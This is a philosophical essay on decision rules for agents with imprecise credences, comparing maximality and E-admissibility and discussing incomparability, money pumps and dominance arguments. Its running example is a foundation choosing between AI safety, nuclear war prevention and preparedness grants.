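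Every E-admissible act is maximal. If A is E-admissible, the set contains a probability function P under which no option has a higher expected value than A. No option can then have a higher expected value than A under every function in the set, so A is maximal.

When there are only two options, every maximal option is also E-admissible. If A is maximal on a menu of A and B, then A's expected value is at least as high as B's under at least one probability function in the set. Since B is the only alternative, A has the highest expected value under that function and is E-admissible. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the same options in a straight choice between one AI grant and one nuclear grant. With three or more options this argument fails, because the function under which A's expected value is at least as high as B's may not be one under which it is at least as high as C's.

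Interval dominance excludes fewer options than maximality or E-admissibility. Suppose one AI grant averts twice as much risk as another under every probability function, with expected values from 0.5 to 20 for the first and from 0.25 to 10 for the second. Interval dominance yields no preference between them, because the first grant's lowest value (0.5) is less than the second's highest (10). Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains that the rule compares one act under one function with the other act under a different function, and concludes that it is too permissive. It can still serve as a quick first filter, because anything it excludes is also neither maximal nor E-admissible. For 100 proposals, Troffaes counts 200 calculations of lower and upper expected values for interval dominance and 9,900 calculations for maximality.

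### Three grants

Maximality and E-admissibility can differ once there are three options. Suppose a foundation can afford one of three grants, for AI safety, for preventing nuclear war, or for general preparedness, such as food stores and plans for rebuilding after a disaster. Its representor contains two probability functions, with invented numbers. Function 1 assigns a probability of 0.5 per cent to an existential catastrophe from AI this century and the same probability to one from nuclear war. Function 2 assigns them 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Someone unmoved by the arguments about power-seeking AI might have credences like function 1, and someone persuaded by them might have credences like function 2.

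The AI grant reduces the risk from AI by one part in 10,000, and the nuclear grant reduces the risk from nuclear war by one part in 1,000. Under function 1, the risk from AI is 0.005, so the AI grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 × 1/10,000, or half a millionth. The preparedness grant lowers it by two millionths under either function. If all existential catastrophes are equally bad, ranking the grants by these reductions is the same as ranking them by expected value.

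| Catastrophe averted, in millionths | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI grant | 0.5 | 20 |
| Nuclear grant | 5 | 1 |
| Preparedness grant | 2 | 2 |

No grant beats another under both functions. The AI grant loses to the other two under function 1 and beats them under function 2. The nuclear grant beats preparedness under function 1 and loses to it under function 2. So all three are maximal, and the foundation may choose any of them.

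E-admissibility permits only the nuclear grant, which is best under function 1, and the AI grant, which is best under function 2. It rules out funding preparedness, which comes second under both.

The same result can arise with a continuous range of probability functions, as in an example from Schervish and colleagues. Two bets each pay 1 unit, on opposite outcomes, and a third option pays 0.4 whatever happens. The probability of the first outcome may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, so each bet's expected value also ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Under every function at least one bet is worth 0.5 or more, so the sure 0.4 is never best. But neither bet beats it under every function, so it is still maximal. Gamma-maximin, a worst-case rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value, would even require the sure 0.4 here, and preparedness in the foundation's case.

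Troffaes notes that under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, narrowing the representor can only shrink the set of permitted options. If the foundation learned enough to discard function 2, it would have to make the nuclear grant under both maximality and E-admissibility.

### Splitting the budget

So far the foundation has had to put all its money into one grant. Suppose it can instead give half to AI and half to nuclear work, and that half a grant achieves half as much. The even split averts (0.5 + 5)/2 = 2.75 millionths under function 1 and (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5 under function 2. Preparedness averts 2 under each, so the split beats it under both functions, and preparedness is no longer even maximal. Any other division that gives AI between about 6 and 66 per cent of the money also beats preparedness under both functions.

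The even split is maximal. Moving money towards AI lowers expected value under function 1, and moving money towards nuclear work lowers it under function 2, so no other division is better under both. But the even split is not E-admissible on these two functions, because giving everything to nuclear work is best under function 1 and giving everything to AI is best under function 2.

That changes if the foundation adds all the mixtures of the two functions, meaning weighted averages of their probabilities, to its representor. If function 2 has weight *w*, the AI grant averts 0.5 + 19.5*w* millionths and the nuclear grant averts 5 − 4*w*. These are equal when *w* is 4.5/23.5, or about 0.19. Under that mixture an AI catastrophe has a probability of about 4.2 per cent and a nuclear one about 0.42 per cent, and each grant averts about 4.2 millionths. Every division of the money between them averts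 the same amount, so every division is tied for best and therefore E-admissible. The nuclear grant alone is best at any lower weight, and the AI grant alone at any higher weight.

Both rules therefore permit the foundation to split its budget, but they also permit it to give everything to AI or everything to nuclear work. Someone who thinks an undecided foundation *ought* to hedge needs a reason beyond these rules.

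Diminishing returns provide part of one. Suppose that half a grant achieves 60 per cent of what a whole grant does, because the money goes to the best projects first. The even split then averts 3.3 millionths under function 1 and 12.6 under function 2. It beats both giving everything to AI and giving everything to nuclear work under every mixture that gives function 2 a weight between about 0.13 and 0.27. This supports the split more strongly than a tie would, but giving everything to AI is still best at higher weights, so that option remains permitted.

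Adding mixtures of the two functions to the representor makes no difference to maximality, because an act that beats another under both functions also beats it under any weighted average of them. But it can change which acts are E-admissible. Suppose the preparedness grant averted 4.5 millionths under both functions instead of 2. It would still be second best under each, so it would not be E-admissible if the representor contained only those two functions. Yet it would be the best grant under the mixture that gives function 2 a weight of 0.19, averting 4.5 millionths when no other grant averts more than 4.2. It is hard to see why a foundation that cannot decide between the two functions should be forbidden to choose the grant that is best under a mixture of them.

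This favours Levi's original version of the rule, which requires representors to contain all the mixtures of their members. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, drop that requirement. One reason to do so is that mixing probability functions can make events dependent even when every function treats them as independent, as happened with the two experts. A foundation sure of the independence would want to leave such mixtures out, but E-admissibility would then forbid some compromises only because those mixtures were missing.

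### When the two rules coincide

Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options if the menu is convex and the representor is convex and closed. A convex menu contains every mixture of its options, where a mixture may be a division of the budget or a lottery that selects one of the options. A convex representor contains every mixture of its probability functions, and a closed representor contains the functions on its boundary.

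Every E-admissible option is maximal, so only the converse needs an argument. Suppose option G is not E-admissible, so that under each function some option beats it. Imagine a game in which Ann picks a mixture of options, Bob picks a function, and Ann wins the amount by which her mixture's expected value exceeds G's. Whichever function Bob picks, some option would have won Ann a positive amount, and because the representor is closed, Bob cannot make that amount arbitrarily small. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single mixture beats G under every function. The menu is convex, so that mixture is on it, and G is therefore not maximal. Schervish and colleagues also show that the winning mixture need only combine options that are themselves best under some function.

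The three grants illustrate the result. If the foundation gives about 17 per cent of its budget to AI and the rest to nuclear work, it averts about 4.2 millionths under both functions. By the minimax theorem, this equals what the AI and nuclear grants each avert under the mixture of functions at which they tie. If preparedness averts less than this under both functions, the 17 per cent division beats it under both, and preparedness is not best under any mixture. If preparedness averts more under both functions, it is best under at least one mixture, and no division between AI and nuclear work beats it under both. Maximality and E-admissibility give the same answer in either case.

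Both conditions are necessary. When the foundation can divide its money but considers only the two functions, the even split is maximal but not E-admissible. When it considers all mixtures of the functions but can't divide its money, preparedness is maximal but not E-admissible.

The requirement that the representor be closed matters less in practice. Schervish and colleagues construct a menu of three options and a convex representor that is missing part of its boundary, including a probability function under which all three options would tie. Without that function, one option is never best, yet no mixture of the other two beats it under every function in the representor. The example matters mathematically because it shows that E-admissibility can distinguish two representors that lead to the same choices under maximality. But a foundation that is unsure whether its range of credences in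 an AI catastrophe extends to 0.04 or 0.05 does not need to distinguish a range that includes 0.04 from one that stops just short of it.

Ordinary menus are finite and do not contain every mixture. De Bock (2020) proves in *Archimedean Choice Functions* that for any representor with more than one function, the rules differ on some finite menu. Maximality is what he calls binary, meaning that an agent may choose an option from a menu exactly when she may choose it in a pairwise contest with each alternative. E-admissibility is "mixing", meaning roughly that an agent who would reject an option if mixtures of the alternatives were available must also reject it when they are not. Given some shared background conditions, binariness singles out maximality and mixingness singles out E-admissibility. An agent who accepts both principles must maximise expected value under a single probability function.

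Each principle looks reasonable by itself, so critics of imprecise credences can present De Bock's result as an argument for precision. Someone who keeps imprecise credences has to say which principle she gives up and why.

### Options that are never best

The usual complaint about maximality is that it permits acts like the preparedness grant, which are maximal even though they do not have the highest expected value on any probability function the agent considers acceptable. Mogensen lists this first among the rule's faults. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends E-admissibility against "maximalists" on this point. He holds that a rational choice must maximise expected utility according to some probability distribution, even if the distribution varies from one choice to the next.

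Troffaes makes the complaint more precise with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. One option pays 2.35 for certain, a second pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The sure 2.35 is maximal. But an agent who takes the second option with a 20 per cent chance and the third with an 80 per cent chance has an expected gain of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she can expect more than 2.35 without any view about the coin. This criticism does not apply to E-admissible options. If an option is E-admissible, no rival has a higher expected value under at least one probability function in the set. A mixture of rivals cannot have a higher expected value under that function either, because its expected value is an average of theirs.

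A maximalist can answer that if the agent can choose the mixture, it belongs on the menu, and maximality already forbids the sure 2.35. If she can't choose it, it is unclear why it should count against an option she can choose. This reply has some force for a graduate choosing between full-time careers in AI safety, nuclear policy and disaster preparedness, since she can hardly pursue two of them half-time. But she could toss a coin, and an agent who can randomise has a convex menu. If the careers had the same payoffs as the grants, an even chance of an AI or a nuclear career would then beat preparedness under both functions. If the coin selects AI, however, she has to begin a career that she does not prefer to preparedness, and whether she should carry on is a question about sequences of choices.

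The best argument for maximality is that whenever it excludes an option, the agent can name a better one. E-admissibility excludes preparedness even though neither the AI grant nor the nuclear grant is better, since it permits both options when the menu contains only preparedness and one of those grants. So no pairwise preferences that stay fixed across menus could produce the choices that E-admissibility permits. Mogensen says that the rule violates binary independence, the requirement that an agent's preference between two acts be the same whatever else is on the menu. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) treats maximality as an approximation to E-admissibility that discards all information except pairwise preferences.

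A defender of E-admissibility can reply that the director is asking the wrong question. The nuclear grant is better than preparedness under function 1, and the AI grant is better under function 2. So one of the two grants is better than preparedness whichever function is right, although the foundation can't tell which grant it is. That may be reason enough to reject preparedness. But precise agents often rightly choose an option that they know is not the best. Suppose one of two strong drugs would certainly cure a patient and the other would kill her, and her doctor doesn't know which is which. The doctor may prescribe a mild drug instead. Preparedness resembles the mild drug, but the mild drug is the right choice because it has the highest expected value once the doctor weighs the possibilities. Preparedness does not have the highest expected value on any weighting of the two functions.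 If it averted 4.5 millionths, it would have the highest expected value on some weighting, and E-admissibility with the mixtures included would permit it. The doctor's case therefore supports Levi's version of the rule more than it supports maximality.

Mogensen also compares maximality with supervaluationism, a theory of vague language on which "he is bald" is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making "bald" exact. Under maximality, similarly, an agent prefers one act to another only if every function in her representor ranks them that way. The comparison can also be used to support E-admissibility. Under each function, some grant is better than preparedness, so a supervaluationist would call it true that some grant is better, even though no particular grant is better under both. Mogensen can resist this argument because he claims only a resemblance. On his account, when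 the functions disagree, it is false that the agent prefers one act to the other, whereas a supervaluationist would say that it is neither true nor false.

Neither rule requires bets that together guarantee a loss. Schervish and colleagues call an option favourable if it is the only permitted choice when the alternative is doing nothing. They prove that no finite collection of favourable options can add up to a guaranteed loss. A guaranteed loss would have a negative expected value under every probability function, so under each function at least one of the options would have a negative expected value, and that option would not be favourable. The result does not cover passing up a sure gain, which is the subject of Elga's argument.

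### When a third option appears

Under both rules, adding an option to the menu can change whether an existing option is permitted. If the menu contains only the AI grant and preparedness, either rule permits both, since the AI grant is better under function 2 and preparedness is better under function 1. If the even split is added, both rules exclude preparedness, because the even split is better under both functions. They still permit the AI grant, because it remains the best option under function 2.

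This violates expansion consistency (Sen's condition β). The condition says that if an agent may choose either A or B from a menu, and may still choose B when options are added, then she may still choose A. Agents who maximise expected value under one probability function always satisfy it, because any two options they may choose are exactly equal in value, so whatever beats one beats the other. An agent with imprecise credences may be permitted to choose either of two options that are not equal in value, and there is then no reason to expect a third option to affect both in the same way. The violation results from gaps in the ranking and does not show that either rule is irrational.

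However, adding an option to the menu can more easily rule out existing options under E-admissibility than under maximality. If the foundation adds the nuclear grant to the menu of AI and preparedness, preparedness stays maximal but is no longer E-admissible. Maximality rules out preparedness only if a single option beats it under every probability function in the set. E-admissibility rules it out if at least one option beats it under each function, even if it isn't the same option each time.

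Mogensen illustrates how the choice between these rules could matter to donors by comparing the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. Suppose that under some probability function Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value because bed nets increase the population, with bad later effects. Under that function, a family-planning charity that slows population growth would presumably be better than Make-A-Wish. If there is such a charity for every function that favours Make-A-Wish over bed nets, E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish. Maximality permits it unless a single charity beats Make-A-Wish under every function. Mogensen is unsure whether enough such charities exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have failed or done harm, and a family-planning programme may have unwelcome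 side effects.

The same reasoning applies to preparedness. If a foundation prefers preparedness to AI work only because it fears that AI safety research will speed up dangerous AI, E-admissibility requires it to ask whether some other grant would address that fear more directly. That seems a good question whichever rule the foundation follows. But the answer depends on how completely the foundation has listed its options, and under E-admissibility even an option it does not want can affect which of the others it may choose.

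### Ellsberg's urn

Mogensen's other argument for maximality uses a version of Ellsberg's betting problem with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Mogensen says that E-admissibility rules out this pair of preferences and maximality permits it. If preferring known odds is rational, this would count in favour of maximality.

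Suppose each bet pays $100 and the probability of blue may be anything from 0 to two thirds. A bet on red has an expected value of $33, and a bet on blue has one between $0 and $67. A bet on "blue or yellow" has an expected value of $67, and a bet on "red or yellow" has one between $33 and $100. Neither bet in either pair has the higher expected value under every probability function. Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, and here both permit either bet in each pair. An agent who faces the pairs separately may therefore take red and then "blue or yellow" without breaking either rule.

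Mogensen is right that no single probability function makes red strictly better than blue and "blue or yellow" strictly better than "red or yellow". But E-admissibility does not require a chosen option to be strictly better than the rest, or the agent to use the same function for both choices. If Mogensen means strict preferences, maximality does not imply them either, because under maximality an agent prefers red to blue only if red has the higher expected value under every function, and red does not.

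The rules might still come apart if the agent has to settle both bets in advance, as a single plan. She then has four plans to choose from, and if *b* is the probability of blue, their expected winnings are:

| Plan | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Red, then "blue or yellow" | $100 |
| Blue, then "red or yellow" | $100 |
| Red, then "red or yellow" | $133 − $100*b* |
| Blue, then "blue or yellow" | $67 + $100*b* |

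When *b* is one third, all four plans are worth $100, so the plan that most people like is tied for best and is E-admissible. At any other value of *b*, one of the last two plans is better. Like the even split between AI and nuclear work, the popular plan is permitted only because everything ties under one probability function. Mogensen's range for *b*, from 0 to two thirds, includes one third. Maximality and E-admissibility would disagree about the plan only if the representor excluded that value, for example because the agent was certain that blue and yellow were not equally likely but had no idea which was more likely.

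So the urn gives little support to maximality over E-admissibility. Both rules permit people to choose known odds, but neither requires it. Someone who thinks that betting on blue would be a mistake needs a rule that gives special weight to bad cases, such as gamma-maximin, which favors red because its expected value is $33 and blue's lowest expected value is zero.

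## Incomparability: how it differs from equality and whether it is rational

In the three-grant example, the AI grant averts 0.5 millionths of an existential catastrophe under function 1 and 20 millionths under function 2, while the nuclear grant averts 5 millionths under function 1 and 1 millionth under function 2. The two grants are not equally good, even though maximality and E-admissibility both permit a foundation choosing between them to make either one.

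### The small-improvement test

Suppose the nuclear grant becomes 10 per cent more effective, so that it averts 5.5 millionths under function 1 and 1.1 under function 2. It has improved under both functions, but the AI grant is still better under function 2 and worse under function 1, so the foundation still cannot rank the two. If the AI grant and the original nuclear grant were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The improved nuclear grant is better than the original but not better than the AI grant, so the original two are not equally good.

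Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Here, incomparability is always relative to a representor and a decision rule. A foundation whose representor contained only function 1 would rank the nuclear grant first. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls the pattern insensitivity to mild sweetening. Other writers use the term "incommensurability", which has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that some philosophers use it for cases where, for example, a person finds oatmeal clearly better than cereal but can't say how much better. She can still rank the two, so they are not incomparable in the sense used here.

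Large enough changes in effectiveness do produce a ranking. If the nuclear grant became more than 20 times as effective, it would beat the AI grant under both functions, and if it fell below a tenth of its present effectiveness, it would lose under both. The two are incomparable across the 200-fold range in between. By contrast, the slightest change in either grant's effectiveness would break an exact tie.

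### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Incomparability differs from not knowing which option is better. Suppose someone puts $10 in one envelope and $20 in another and shuffles them. You don't know which envelope is better, but each has an expected value of $15, so you should be indifferent between them. If a dollar were added to one, you should prefer that one. Incomparability also isn't always a sign of unfinished thinking, since a foundation might know its own representor perfectly and still find two grants incomparable.

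Some philosophers, including John Broome, explain apparent incomparability as vagueness. On their view, "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. It is then indeterminate whether the AI grant is better than the nuclear grant, but still true that the AI grant is better, worse or equally good. If the grants are incomparable, all three claims are false. Gustafsson, who defends the view that rational preferences have no gaps, argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that this difference affects a well-known argument that preferences must be transitive (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C). He thinks the argument fails if rational preferences can have gaps but works if they can only be indeterminate.

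Ruth Chang proposes that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation parity. Her Chaining Argument for it can be adapted to the grants. The adapted argument starts with a nuclear grant so ineffective that the AI grant is clearly better, and the nuclear grant is then improved in tiny steps. Chang argues that a tiny improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, the grants are still comparable when the nuclear grant reaches its actual effectiveness. Since neither grant is better at that point and they are not equal, a fourth relation must hold between them.

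Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with", just as the old puzzle about removing grains one at a time relies on the vagueness of "heap". The problem is easy to see with a set of probability functions, because one tiny step does make the difference. The AI grant stops being better when the nuclear grant reaches a tenth of its actual effectiveness. Parity may still correctly describe some conflicts between values. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* uses it to argue that stewardship, justice and fairness towards future generations may not fit on one scale with their welfare. But maximality permits the foundation to make either grant whether or not the two are on a par, so nothing below depends on parity.

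### Gaps from credences and gaps from values

The foundation in the three-grant example can rank outcomes. It thinks all existential catastrophes are equally bad and prefers a lower chance of one. Its grants are incomparable only because its two probability functions assign different probabilities to the catastrophes.

A foundation can also have exact credences and be unable to weigh what is at stake. Suppose it holds only function 2, with its probabilities of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI and 0.1 per cent for one from nuclear war. The other figures are those of the foundation's first example: a 30 per cent chance of nuclear war, a billion deaths if the war stops short of an existential catastrophe, and the loss of eight billion present and 100 trillion future lives in an existential catastrophe of either kind. If the nuclear grant removes one part in 1,000 of the risk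 of any nuclear war, the results are:

| Expected lives saved | AI grant | Nuclear grant |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 160,000 | about 300,000 |
| Future people included | 2 billion | about 100 million |

If the foundation can't decide whether to count the absence of future people as a loss, it has one probability function and two value functions, which rank the grants in opposite orders. Here too, the two grants remain unranked even if the nuclear grant becomes 10 per cent more effective.

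A foundation can face both kinds of gap at once, and to rank the two risks it then needs agreement across every combination of probabilities and values. A better estimate of AI risk could close a gap that comes from credences. It would do much less for a foundation that is unsure whether future people count, because that question needs moral argument. Among the objections to incomparability, Elga's bets are a problem for imprecise credences, while the argument from Tarsney and colleagues is mainly about values.

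### Elga's two bets

Suppose your credence in some proposition H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. You learn that you will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and you get no new evidence about H in between. One bet pays $15 if H is false and costs you $10 if H is true. The other pays $15 if H is true and costs you $10 if H is false. If you take both, you win one and lose the other, so you gain $5 for certain.

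If *p* is the probability of H, the expected value of the bet against H is 15 − 25*p* dollars, and that of the bet on H is 25*p* − 10 dollars. An agent with a precise credence refuses the bet against H only if *p* is at least 0.6 and the bet on H only if *p* is at most 0.4, so she never refuses both. Under maximality, you may refuse both and pass up a sure $5, because each bet has a positive expected value under some of your credence functions and a negative one under others. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise credences.

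His argument needs three premises: (1) it is irrational for an agent to refuse both bets when she knows both are coming; (2) an agent with imprecise credences may refuse either bet when she is offered it alone; and (3) whether she may refuse the later bet does not depend on what she did about the earlier one. Denying the first is unattractive, because refusing both bets means turning down free money. Denying the second means giving up both maximality and E-admissibility. The remaining option is to deny the third.

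Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One way to do so is to apply the decision rule to whole plans:

| Plan | Expected value if *p* = 0.1 | Expected value if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Take neither bet | $0 | $0 |
| Take only the bet against H | $12.50 | −$5 |
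| Take only the bet on H | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Take both | $5 | $5 |

Taking both beats taking neither under every function, so maximality forbids a plan to take neither but permits the other three. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga has not made his case.

This reply is weakest once you have refused the first bet, because your plan then requires you to take the second. Someone who was only ever offered the second bet may refuse it, even though she has the same credences as you and stands to win or lose the same amounts. If only money matters to you, it is fair to ask why a bet you have already turned down should make a difference.

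An agent can avoid the question by taking the first bet, because whatever she then does about the second, she will have carried out one of the three permitted plans. So if she foresees that she might refuse the second bet, she can guard against the loss at the start, without having to bind herself later. Her decision about the first bet then depends on what she expects to be offered next, but agents with precise credences also look ahead.

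Another way to avoid the problem is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of its range. Here the midpoint is 0.45, which makes both bets look good. Elga originally objected that agents who follow such rules bet exactly as if they had precise credences. Sarah Moss gave an example of a midpoint bettor whose bets don't match those of any rational agent with precise credences. Elga accepts the example in his published corrections, and he thinks it makes the rule look even worse.

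### Money pumps

Elga's agent misses a gain, whereas an agent in a money pump is led through a series of trades, each of which she is willing to make, and ends up with something worse than she started with. Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to defend all the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness, which says that for any two options you must either prefer one or be indifferent between them.

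Suppose the foundation has promised its money to the improved nuclear grant, then gets a chance to switch to the AI grant. The two are incomparable, so it may switch. It then gets a chance to switch to the ordinary nuclear grant, which is also incomparable to the AI grant, so it may switch again. If it makes both switches, it ends up with a grant that is worse under both functions than the one it started with.

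Nothing forced the foundation to switch, so the example shows only that its preferences allow the loss. It could also have avoided the loss by following a policy of never accepting an option worse than one it has turned down. This policy conflicts with decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still bring about. In an online discussion, Gustafsson confirms that his argument for completeness relies on this principle, which he defends separately. When the foundation considers its second switch, the improved nuclear grant is no longer available, and the ordinary one is not worse than any remaining option. Gustafsson thinks that what the foundation could have chosen earlier should not affect its choice now.

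Separability is plausible because it resembles the advice to ignore sunk costs. If you have a ticket for a play you no longer want to see, the price you paid is no reason to go. But an agent with complete preferences loses nothing by following separability, since choosing the best remaining option never leads her round such a circle. An agent with gaps in her preferences can lose by following it, and she might reasonably blame the principle rather than the gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. He thinks a crucial assumption behind the money-pump argument for completeness is probably false.

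Giving up separability means accepting that rationality places demands on a person's choices over time. Chrisoula Andreou accepts this and, as Thoma (2024) describes her view, holds that an agent should not end up in a worse category of outcome than she could have reached. Thoma notes that this conflicts with "time-slice rationality", the common view that every requirement of rationality concerns a single moment. Thoma agrees with much of Andreou's analysis, but mainly discusses agents whose preferences run in a circle, which is a more serious disorder than a gap in preferences.

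Oddly, the foundation's policy implies that two foundations with the same credences, values and options could have different permissible choices because one once turned down a better grant. That seems acceptable for an organisation that plans ahead, and it is less bad than adopting a precise credence that nothing in the evidence supports. Someone who thinks we can always give a best guess will weigh this differently, since she gives up little by accepting completeness.

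### A dollar in a closed box

Hare's problem arises even when there is only one choice to make. In the version in Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019), you can't rank a voucher for a skiing holiday against one for a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change that. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which voucher goes into a large box and which into a regular one, then added a dollar to the large box.

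| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | Skiing + $1 | Beach + $1 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

Both boxes give you an even chance of each holiday, and one also gives you a dollar. Taking the box with the dollar seems obviously right. But you also know that if you looked inside, you would have no preference. If the coin landed heads, you would be comparing skiing and a dollar with the beach, and if it landed tails, the beach and a dollar with skiing. *The Limits of Kindness*, a review of a later book by Hare in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses the name Deferentialism for the view that you may adopt the attitude of your better-informed self. On the rival view, Prospectism, you must choose based on the chances each option gives you, so you must take the dollar. Hare cautiously favours Prospectism.

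Maximality gives the same answer when incomparability comes from credences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes holds the AI grant and which holds the nuclear grant, and whichever grant is in the first envelope is then made 10 per cent more effective. Under function 1, the first envelope averts (0.55 + 5.5)/2, or about 3.03 millionths, against 2.75 for the second. Under function 2, it averts 11.55, against 10.5. The foundation must therefore choose the first envelope, even though it knows it would have no preference if it could see inside. The critic objects that an agent with gaps in its preferences must break one of two compelling rules, one about chances and the other about deferring to those who know more, while an agent with complete preferences never has to choose between them.

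Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that the deference rule does not hold in general. If one ticket pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails, you should be indifferent between them now, even though your informed self will certainly not be. Similarly, if you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, your informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but you should not bet if the odds are poor. Deference is sensible when you know which option your informed self would prefer, but if you know only that she would lack a preference, it is unclear why you must lack one too.

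They also explain why the dollar should count. Suppose a person can't rank being a lawyer, which pays better, against being a poet, which is more fulfilling. She has two options, and a coin flip will decide which career each one leads to. One option also adds a dollar to the salary. Both give her the same chance of fulfilment, but the one with the extra dollar gives her more money in expectation, so it serves everything she cares about at least as well as the other, even though she can't rank the careers.

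Doody thinks Prospectism has a worse problem, because it sometimes forbids you to choose an option that is certain not to be worse than the alternative and might be better. Francis and Gustafsson doubt that we should follow this kind of reasoning. Suppose you prefer A+ to A but can't rank either against B. Three lotteries each give a one-third chance of A+, B and A, but in different states of the world:

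| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Lottery 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Lottery 3 | B | A | A+ |

Lottery 1 is better than lottery 2 in the first state, and you can't rank them in the others. If you always preferred an option that is better in some states and worse in none, you would prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, lottery 2 to lottery 3 and lottery 3 to lottery 1, although all three offer the same chances. Doody claims only that you may choose such an option, but Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons also support the claim that you must prefer it.

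### The argument from Tarsney and colleagues

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, use the puzzle to argue against incomparability. They rely on two principles. Negative Dominance says that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Personal Good says that a lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

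Let *a* and *b* be two lives that are incomparable for the person who lives them, such as an artist's and a banker's, and let *a*+ be a slightly better version of *a*. A fair coin decides what happens to two people:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann gets *a*, Bob gets *b* | Ann gets *b*, Bob gets *a* |
| Lottery 2 | Ann gets *a*+, Bob gets *a* | Ann gets *b*, Bob gets *b* |

Lottery 2 gives Ann an even chance of *a*+ or *b* instead of *a* or *b* and leaves Bob's prospects unchanged, so Personal Good implies that lottery 2 is better. But if *a* and *b* are incomparable, so are the societies that contain them in different mixtures. Neither outcome of lottery 2 is then better than either outcome of lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that lottery 2 is not better. If both principles are true, there are no incomparable lives. Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to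 whole populations and, with some further assumptions, to lotteries.

Someone who believes in incomparability has good reason to give up Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson give a counterexample about pay. One job package guarantees you $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. Another is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Suppose you would trade money for holiday at a constant rate, which could be anywhere from $1,000 to $4,000 a day. At $1,000 the package with 5 days is better than the guaranteed one, and at $4,000 the package with 55 days is, so you can't rank the guaranteed package against either. But the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so the guaranteed package is better than the gamble at every rate, even though it isn't better than either of the gamble's outcomes.

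Tarsney and colleagues consider this way out and describe a weaker principle to replace Negative Dominance. It requires only that, however we fill the gaps in the ranking, some outcome of the better lottery beats some outcome of the worse one. The two lotteries satisfy it. If we rank *a* at least as high as *b*, the heads outcome of lottery 2 beats both outcomes of lottery 1, and if we rank *b* higher, the tails outcome does. They also show that, even if nothing is incomparable, Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, so at least one of them has exceptions anyway. Lederman shows that, for agents whose rankings have gaps, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, but he also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops Independence.

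The main argument has a further limitation when applied to the foundation, because it concerns incomparable lives and populations and uses lotteries with known probabilities. The foundation that holds functions 1 and 2 can rank every outcome but doesn't know which lottery it faces.

DiGiovanni gives a more general reply to Hare and to Tarsney and colleagues. He argues that an impartial altruist needs a reason to expect better consequences from an option to be justified in preferring it, and that principles about deference or dominance, like money pumps, provide no such reason. He is right that a foundation persuaded by Tarsney and colleagues would have learned nothing about whether to fund AI work or nuclear work. But this does not show that the grants are incomparable. If the principles are true, either one grant is better or they are equal, and the foundation does not know which. His reply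 therefore gives more support to the claim that the foundation has no justified preference than to the claim that no ranking exists.

### "You have to choose anyway"

People often object that incomparability makes no practical difference because the foundation has to do something with its money. On this view, making the AI grant means ranking it first.

People can choose between two options without judging either to be better. Someone who takes one of two identical tins from a shelf has not judged it to be better, and neither has the foundation if it tosses a coin or makes the AI grant because that application arrived first. The small-improvement test distinguishes the cases. If the foundation had ranked the AI grant first, it would regard making the nuclear grant as a mistake. If it had judged the grants equal, a 10 per cent improvement in the nuclear grant would have made it prefer that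 one.

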